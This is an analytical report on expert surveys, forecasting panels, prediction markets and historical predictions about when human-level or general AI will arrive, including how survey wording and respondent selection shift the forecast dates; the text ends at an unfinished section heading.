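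Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The main question about timing is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say HLMI exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

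Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, to judge feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Their forecasts are therefore conditional on that assumption and concern a very demanding milestone.

| Survey | Authors invited from | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
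| 2016 | Two conferences | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | Two conferences | 738 | 17% | 2059 |
| 2023 | Five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | Five conferences and a journal | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The forecast date barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 12 years earlier, from 2059 to 2047, in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. Grace and colleagues later recalculated the 2022 figure as 2060, which makes the change 13 years. AI Impacts also invited authors from four more venues in 2023, but this seems to have had little effect on the answers.

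AI Impacts released the fourth set of results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, then removed people it had invited by mistake. The researchers answered before GPT-5, Mythos and Astra existed. Their forecast of 2042 describes opinion at the end of 2024, though it is often reported as new.

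Other surveys from the same period gave similar dates. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), based on answers collected in 2012 and 2013, reported a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a survey in late 2019, reported a 50% chance by 2060 of machines that could do every or almost every task people can do.

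### Turning three answers into a curve

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three pairs of numbers, each consisting of a year and a probability. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The analysts fit a gamma distribution to these points. This is a curve that starts at zero today, rises to a peak and has a long tail of late dates. Its density is proportional to

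*t*^(*k* − 1) × e^(−*t*/*θ*)

where *t* is the number of years from now, and the analysts choose *k* and *θ* to bring the curve as close as possible to the answers. With *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17, the curve reaches 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53. It can't usually match all three answers exactly because it has only two adjustable numbers. It also supplies figures that the researcher never gave, such as a 24% chance within ten years.

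Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so it can't represent a respondent's belief that there is a one-in-five chance high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will never happen. The fitted curve instead assigns that probability to very late dates.

The analysts then average everyone's probabilities for each year. The result for three imaginary respondents looks like this.

| Chance of HLMI | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
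|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 60% | 85% | 97% | 100% |
| Moderate | 20% | 45% | 75% | 98% |
| Sceptic | 2% | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| Average | 27% | 45% | 62% | 83% |

The average of the three fitted curves passes 50% around 2049. The curves' individual medians are about 2032, 2047 and 2100, so averaging those years would give 2060, and taking the middle one would give 2047. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement.

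The combined curve is wider than most individual ones because it includes both each person's uncertainty and the disagreement between them. This particularly affects the early dates. The 2023 survey's combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, but the typical researcher did not necessarily give it 10%. The average would have been the same if one respondent in five had said 50% and the rest had said zero.

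### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts tests its questions by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups. Some respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and give the number of years until each is reached. Others see three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and give the probability for each. Both groups are estimating points on the same curve, so the wording shouldn't affect their answers.

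In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depended heavily on how the question was asked. Respondents who gave years for set probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, around 2040, while those who gave probabilities for set years put it 34 years away, around 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from weighting the two groups equally, and nobody knows which version of the question produces more accurate forecasts.

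One possible explanation is that each version of the question hints at an answer. Asking for the year in which HLMI becomes 90% likely assumes there is such a year. Asking about 50 years from now suggests that HLMI could easily take that long, and a cautious person may be reluctant to assign a high probability to something so strange at any of the dates offered.

The other comparison produced an even larger gap. AI Impacts asked some respondents about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their forecasts were more than half a century later than those for machines being able to do every task. Yet an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so full automation should have arrived or be close once machines can do every task.

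| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents expect full automation to come later when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues undisturbed. Respondents may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or imagine employers replacing their staff despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. And before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when AI could automate the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated.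 Thinking about particular jobs first may make full automation seem further off.

Some of these explanations would make the two answers consistent. If respondents took the second question to be about adoption, they could sensibly expect HLMI in 2047 and full automation much later. A gap of 69 years is harder to explain this way, because employers would have a strong reason to adopt machines that do everything better and more cheaply. Adamczewski argues for combining the answers to both questions, which would give a later date than the HLMI figure that newspapers usually print.

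The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) changed by 19 years between 2016 and 2024. It changed by 17 years depending on whether respondents were asked for a year or a probability, and by much more when they were asked about occupations instead of tasks. Researchers who had already worked out a probability distribution would give nearly the same answer to every version of the question. Most seem to form an estimate when they read the question, based on what it brings to mind.

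Other results also suggest that these beliefs are unsettled. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for 32 individual tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 moved later, while the date for AI being able to do all tasks moved 13 years earlier. This is partly because respondents expected most of the individual tasks within ten years, so those dates had little room to move earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in 2019. Their combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, although they expected several nearer milestones sooner than before. The group was too small for the 14-year change to be statistically significant.

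Respondents also underestimate how much they disagree. In 2023, only 10% thought their view of high-level machine intelligence differed "a lot" from the typical researcher's, yet individual forecasts varied widely.

The trend is more reliable than any single date. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical, so any bias from the wording should affect every survey in much the same way. In 2023, even the version of the question that produces later forecasts gave a wait of 34 years, compared with 37 years for both versions combined in 2022. Researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner, though it is unclear how soon they expect it.

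### Forecasts for single tasks

The surveys also ask for forecasts about specific tasks, which are easier to check. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to.

| Task | Survey | 50% chance by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a good high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | Met by 2023 |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | Probably met early |
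| Install the wiring in a new home | 2023 | 2040 | Not met |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2023 | 2045 | Probably met |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2024 | about 2054 | Claimed, partly checked |

The essay forecast, from the 2016 survey published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), was about three years too late. The website forecast was probably too late as well, given the length of the software tasks that the best models can now complete.

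The largest errors are in mathematics. The survey's forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares this forecast with OpenAI's claim in September 2026 to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

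Mathematicians have not yet confirmed the Navier–Stokes solution, and Todd expects formal validation to take up to several years. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each Millennium problem, waits at least two years after a solution is published before it considers an award. If experts find a serious gap in the proof, AI will not have solved a Millennium problem.

The hundreds of results that OpenAI published in October are a separate test. Mistakes in the reasoning are very unlikely where a computer has checked a proof line by line. People still have to confirm that the statement given to the computer matches the original problem and judge whether the problem was important. The results without computer-checked proofs remain unverified.

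Even if the Navier–Stokes solution turns out to be wrong, the forecast for publishable theorems looks nearly two decades too late. The accuracy of the forecast for open problems would then depend on how hard a problem must be to count as similar to a Millennium problem.

A 50% date of 2054 still leaves some chance of an early success. If the researchers had thought the chance was the same every year, they would have put the chance of a solution by September 2026 at about 4%. Their actual figure was probably somewhat higher, because the average would include a few people who expected rapid progress. Todd put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at only 7%. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known solutions, such as those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

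The mathematics forecast also fits badly with the HLMI forecast. At the end of 2024 respondents expected machines to do every task better than people by 2042, but not to solve a major open problem until 12 years later. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, because people have failed to solve these problems too, so machines could outperform every mathematician and still fail. But one would surely not expect millions of cheap machines that were better than the best mathematicians to take another 12 years. From 2023 to 2024 the mathematics date also moved about four years later, while the HLMI date moved five years earlier. The combined forecasts don't describe one coherent future, though no single respondent need hold both views, because different respondents answer different task questions.

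The forecasting errors so far are mostly in writing, programming and mathematics, where present training methods work best. They are therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of the wiring forecast, which could be too early.

### Whether researchers think scaling will be enough

In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey by its panel on the future of AI research. The panel asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Of 475 respondents, about two-thirds of whom worked in universities, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

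The question has no date in it, although people often quote this figure as evidence that researchers think AGI is far away. Carmack thinks a handful of insights are missing but still expected signs of life by 2030, and Hassabis lists several unsolved problems but expects AGI within a few years. Both could have given the majority answer. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning was only a few months old as a commercial method, so some respondents might have counted it as a current approach and others as a new one.

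In an online survey from October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about both the timing and method of achieving AGI. The Romanian technology site Playtech reports the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In the survey, AGI meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.

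Of the researchers surveyed, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, for a total of 66%. Yet 52.4% said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 26.2% said present methods might be enough and only 19.4% said they were. At least 18% of the researchers must therefore have said both that AGI needed a breakthrough and that it already existed or would arrive within five years. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon, although a few may have answered carelessly.

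The Cybernews dates are much earlier than AI Impacts' 2042, but the Cybernews definition leaves out physical work and cost, and 103 people are too few to represent the field. The difference therefore doesn't show that researchers have changed their minds since 2024.

### Who answers the surveys

The choice of respondents can shift a survey's forecast date as easily as the wording of its questions. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticises Müller and Bostrom's choice of respondents. Only 29 of their 170 respondents were among the most-cited AI researchers. The largest group was 72 people from a conference on AGI, who had chosen to work on building general intelligence and were also the most eager to answer.

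AI Impacts tries to avoid selection bias by writing to every author it can find from its chosen venues. According to its *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to take part. The organisers also paid respondents and sent many reminders. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

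Most people invited to these surveys don't answer. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted its value because only 15% responded, and researchers who aren't concerned about AI may never have opened it. AI Impacts replies that a rate of around 10% is normal when more than 20,000 people are invited. That is a reasonable defence of the organisers' effort, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased result. For example, if the 15% who answered gave HLMI by 2047 an average chance of 50%, and the other 85% would have said 35%, the average for everyone invited would be about 37%.

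AI Impacts has some evidence that the bias is smaller than that. In its 2023 survey, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very capable machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else, 5%. Activists therefore probably didn't produce the extinction result. This is weaker evidence about the forecast dates, because someone can expect HLMI soon without worrying about it.

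One measured response bias makes the published date too late. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, but were 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond.

The survey probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its sample. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from these companies and from universities. The academics were more sceptical that automating AI research could lead to explosive growth. A sample with more company researchers might therefore give an earlier date, though not necessarily a more accurate one. Company researchers see new models before anyone else, but many own shares in their companies, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely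 to join such companies.

### Whether AI researchers are good forecasters

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting. A researcher who knows why a model fails today doesn't necessarily know how much companies will spend in 2030, or how fast chip factories will expand. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for only five years.

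The researchers' answers about what causes AI progress give some reason to doubt their forecasts. AI Impacts asked how much slower AI would have advanced over the previous decade with only half as much of various inputs. On average, respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms the least. Epoch AI's measurements suggest nearly the reverse, since better algorithms have recently contributed more than twice as much to the growth of effective compute as cheaper chips have. The survey answers and these measurements can't be compared exactly, because researchers need plentiful computing to discover better algorithms. Many respondents also answered 0% or 100%, which made Grace and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood the question.

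Respondents may also have misjudged their own field. When they named a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over, 91 answers fell under "computer and mathematical" work, the most common category, and 56 under healthcare. Since then, AI has advanced fastest in programming and mathematics. Programmers and mathematicians know the difficulties of their own work, so other people's jobs can look simple by comparison.

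Forecasters usually improve by finding out when they are wrong, but AI Impacts recruits a new sample for each survey, so its surveys don't build a track record for individual respondents. The LEAP expert panel is better suited to building one because it repeatedly asks the same people about nearer events.

AI Impacts itself recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. It argues that governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future, and that guesses from many well-informed people are better than unstated ones. This seems right, but it gives little reason to plan around 2042 in particular.

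The HLMI date has moved earlier in every survey, but this trend is a weak reason to subtract a few more years in anticipation of the next one. A good forecast already includes everything the forecaster expects to learn, so researchers who could foresee that they would say 2035 next time should say 2035 now. The trend also rests mainly on two changes, of 12 years and then 5, because the date hardly moved from 2016 to 2022. The unexpected progress in mathematics since December 2024 is a better reason to expect an earlier date in the next survey.

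## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, forecasting panels and prediction platforms let the same people revise their answers to precisely worded questions, and they score each answer once the outcome is clear. Over time, the scores show who forecasts well, at least about events a year or two away. So far, these track records come mostly from questions about AI's scores on standard tests.

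### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three rounds. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people whose past forecasts, mostly about world events, were unusually accurate.

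Panellists answer five or six questions a month and explain their reasoning. For a quantity such as a test score, they estimate the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Experts receive about $167 per survey, plus prizes for accuracy. The institute awards these prizes using scoring rules that, like the Brier score, give people their best expected result when they report what they believe.

Writing good questions is hard even with this much care. The institute had to discard one about AI in schools because so many panellists misread it.

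Like the AI Impacts surveys, LEAP has a problem with non-response. Only about 7% of the 4,013 experts on its lists took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the answers of under-represented groups, which barely changed the results. That is reassuring, although weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences.

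The four professions gave much the same forecasts. About half of the spread came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### LEAP's forecast of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It is compared with professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if they improve with AI's help. The panel answered the AGI question between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

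Reports of this definition vary, partly because a footnote in the same post words it differently. The footnote requires AI to beat "the top human performance" on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, and it doesn't mention cost. The best performer in a profession is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile. Even the main definition is demanding, since a system that failed in one occupation, such as diplomacy, would not qualify. But it is easier to meet than the HLMI definition in the AI Impacts surveys, because it excludes physical work and allows AI to cost more than people.

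The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do agree, the median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median forecast for the year, on the same condition, is 2047.

These answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 50%), not 50%, because the 50% applies only if the panel agrees at some point before 2100.

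| Year | Chance by then if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. This happens around 2057, because 62.5% is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The condition therefore makes the experts' median about seven years earlier. The calculation is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate answers, and the typical expert may not have given both.

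Panellists were also forecasting each other's opinions. A majority might not recognise AGI until years after it arrived, as the quarrel over GPT-6 Astra suggests. A forecaster who expects such a delay should give a later date than for AGI itself. It is also unclear who would be on the panel in 2050. However, a vote gives a definite answer to a question that no single test could settle.

Forecasts of opinion are easy to misreport. In its first round, LEAP asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had best matched a "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" scenario. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After commenters on its post *Introducing LEAP* pointed this out,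 the institute revised the post and the report. The AGI question avoids this mistake by asking for the probability of a majority.

The Forecasting Research Institute's next round, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes and other harms, not the date of AGI.

### Metaculus and its two AGI questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a probability distribution for an event and change it at any time. The site combines the distributions into a community forecast. People often quote two of its questions as forecasts of AGI, but their criteria differ from LEAP's.

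The easier one is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), by a user listed as Anthony. A single system has to do all of the following:

- pass a typed Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award that nobody ever won
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
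- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play

An earlier version was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. "Weakly general" is a better description, because a system could do all four and still be unable to hold a job.

The harder question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it. It also has to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, average 90% on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. The question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a vote by the question's author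 and two AI experts.

Some of these requirements are now poor measures of AI progress. Models have long been good enough at school mathematics, but a developer that trains on text from most of the web can hardly guarantee that it includes fewer than ten SAT exams. A machine does better on the Turing tests if it hides how fast it is and how much it knows. AI companies have little reason to build a machine that passes as human, so the date may depend on whether anyone tries.

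The table gives the community's median date for each question at different times.

| When read | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

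The July 2026 values come from Metaculus's own list of AGI questions. They predate GPT-6 Astra and the mathematical results of that autumn.

Both dates moved later even though AI improved quickly over the period. For the easier question, the passage of time can explain the shift even if no one became more pessimistic. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of such a system before 28 December 2025, 50% before May 2027 and 75% before May 2030. When December passed without one, the first 25% was ruled out. The median of the remaining probability was then the date by which the original forecast had reached 62.5%, somewhere in 2028. Another seven months without such a system would have pushed the median later still, but in July 2026 it was August 2028, so forecasters may have become slightly more optimistic.

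The passage of time can't explain the change in the median for the harder question. In early 2025, Metaculus gave a median of April 2030 and a 25% chance of arrival before October 2026. By August 2025, more than a year before October 2026, the median was more than two years later. The number of forecasters also rose from 1,499 to 1,741, so newcomers may account for part of the change. Between February and March 2026, the median moved earlier, from April 2033 to September 2032.

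Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a copy of the harder question on a site where people bet play money. It has shown an expected year of 2036. This is an average, so a few very late dates can pull it well past the median.

Metaculus's forecast of October 2032 is 18 years earlier than LEAP's 2050 partly because the two forecasts are for different events. A robot that builds model cars and fools judges for two hours could meet Metaculus's criteria without matching a top lawyer, accountant or manager. Metaculus forecasters also choose which questions to answer, so many of those who forecast AGI were probably already interested in it.

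### How the near-term forecasts have fared

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people, about half of them superforecasters, made and debated forecasts. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AGI forecasts with the institute, the four-month process rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal level by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

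AI systems achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.95 and 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One such miss could be bad luck, but the institute found that both groups had also underestimated AI's scores on three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

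LEAP's forecasts are more recent. In October 2026 Todd compared several of them with the outcomes and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress. He had joined the panel in August 2025, so he was also assessing his own forecasts, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. By his count, three of his formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges and two were much too low.

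| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Experts: 31% by end of 2025 | About 40% |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Experts: 75% by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Experts: 14% in 2026 | 33% or 53%, around the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Experts: 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
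| Work assisted by AI | Most panellists: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The experts' forecasts missed most clearly on FrontierMath. Tiers 1–3 are easier than the research-level Tier 4, but their problems can still take an expert hours or days. The 2025 result was high but not shocking, since the typical expert had given a 25% chance that it would exceed 41%. The 2030 forecast was badly wrong. The typical expert gave only a 25% chance that the score would exceed 93% by 2030, but AI reached 94% more than four years early. Epoch AI's later corrections to the test can't explain much of that gap.

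Todd's own FrontierMath forecast, 32% for the end of 2026, is harder to judge because LEAP asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030. If his 32% was really for 2025, he was 8 points too low and close to the median expert. If it was for 2026, he was more than 60 points too low.

The sources also give different scores for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a score of 33%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 shortly after the survey closed in December 2025. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. The institute described its 33% as a minimum, so a later or better run could explain the difference, though this explanation appears in neither source. By either figure, AI had already matched or passed the experts' median forecast of 33% for 2030.

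The error was only three problems, because the set was small. GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 hard problems, and 53% would have been eight. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that earlier models, which had solved one problem each, had together solved three different ones. By that count, GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems AI had already solved.

The time-horizon forecast for the end of 2026 has not yet been proved wrong. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Todd writes that most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI had reached this in April. But three hours was the public's median, and experts forecast 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. Anthropic's Mythos reached 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed, and 80,000 Hours still put the limit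 at about three hours in September. The forecast for longer tasks looks more doubtful. Experts expected eight hours by 2030 and superforecasters by 2028, but eight hours is less than one and a half doublings beyond what Mythos achieved.

The forecast of AI-assisted work was too low partly because LEAP showed its panellists an estimate that AI assisted 2% of American working hours in 2024. The economists who produced that estimate later revised their range to one with a midpoint of 4.1%, so the panellists' forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 was already out of date when they made it.

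Another group of forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked an earlier survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The forecasts for software engineering and AI research tasks were also close. The median forecast was 60% on a test of simple computer use, where the result was 72.6%, and was 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. The two surveys may have differed on FrontierMath because their forecasters had seen different scores. Epoch lists a best score of 24% at the time of the earlier survey, after o3 was announced, whereas LEAP showed its panellists 19%.

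Even in the better survey, the clear errors were all in the same direction. Todd suggests a reason based on his own mistakes. He had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a test can be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a score doubles every six months, from 2% to 4% to 8%, a straight line through the first and last scores gives 14% a year later, but two more doublings give 32%.

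Todd ranks superforecasters below AI experts. The Olympiad forecast supports his ranking, but in LEAP the two groups mostly agree, and superforecasters made bolder forecasts than the experts about eight-hour tasks.

### Whether the AGI dates are also too late

Anyone who expected a test score in 2030 and saw it in 2026 has a reason to expect later milestones sooner too. How much sooner depends on which abilities they think AI still needs to reach AGI. LEAP's conditional median of 2050 was 24 years away when the panel gave it. On FrontierMath, AI made the progress experts expected in less than a quarter of the time they expected. If the whole 24 years were for abilities of that sort, and these also took a quarter of the time, the wait would be six years and AGI would arrive around 2032. If half were for other things, such as managing people or learning on the job, the wait would be 12 + 3,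 or 15 years, and AGI would arrive in 2041. If the tests measured none of the abilities AI still needs, the date would stay at 2050.

The wrong forecasts are little help in choosing between these cases. As in the AI Impacts surveys, they are concentrated in mathematics and programming, whereas LEAP's definition requires AI to excel in every non-physical occupation. They are also not independent, because training models to reason improved the results on all of these tests. Several wrong forecasts may therefore reflect a single failure to anticipate the effect of that training.

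The main evidence against moving the dates is that the economy has changed much less than the test scores. Todd writes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and that they were right. LEAP's median expert expected US white-collar employment to grow by 2% from January 2025 to December 2030, less than the 6.8% implied by the recent trend but far from mass unemployment.

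A correct forecast of little change is weaker support for late AGI dates than it may appear, because people who expect AGI in 2029 could also have predicted an ordinary economy in 2026. Todd, who takes early dates seriously, did predict one.

A forecaster in 2025 who knew that AI would score 94% on FrontierMath in September 2026 would probably have expected a larger effect on jobs and output than has appeared. High scores have turned out to indicate less about AI's usefulness outside the test than many people assumed. It is sensible to expect AGI somewhat sooner, but by much less than the 18 years that FrontierMath alone would suggest.

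In 2025 and again in 2026, LEAP's panellists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants changed their rating by no more than one level.

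Superforecasters' records don't settle the matter either, because they come from much shorter forecasts. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead, but 2047 is more than 7,000 days away. Superforecasters also seem to have lost their lead at short range. An analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026 suggested that AI systems had caught up with them, and in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time.

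As more questions resolve, LEAP's organisers plan to identify the panellists whose near-term forecasts were most accurate and compare their long-range forecasts with everyone else's. If the panellists who were most accurate about 2026 also expect AGI well before 2050, that would be a better reason to prefer an earlier date than the size of any single forecasting error.

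## Predictions by AI pioneers and company heads

The AGI dates reported in newspapers usually come from individuals relying on their own judgement, most of whom publish no calculation or probability. People have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed.

### Simon, Good and Minsky

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date the remark to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. He doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as those done in rough surroundings or face to face.

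That defence is only partly convincing. People have a comparative advantage in the work where machines outperform them by the least, so they could keep some jobs even if machines were better at everything. Simon's prediction is weaker than a prediction of HLMI mainly because he didn't claim that machines would do every task more cheaply. He was still wrong, since machines in 1980 could not do most human work at any price. He had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

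The mathematician I. J. Good gave more exact dates and kept changing them. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5 (roughly 13 to 30 years). In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the hardest problems in science in 1978, 16 years later. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in 24 years, around 1994, give or take ten years.

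The most quoted prediction of the period may have been made up. Darrach (1970), in an article for *Life* magazine, reported that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was describing, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. A researcher who worked on the robot said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context.

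Minsky later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who put the wait at "four to four hundred years". But Muehlhauser found no record of either man saying anything like this before 1977, and the early optimism had failed by then. Even without the *Life* quotation, Minsky was too optimistic. He wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, and nobody disputes that he wrote this.

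Many of his colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult-level machine intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. The famous quotations therefore came from the optimistic end of the field, but the median forecast, between 1992 and 2022, was also too early by most definitions.

### Whether AGI is always twenty years away

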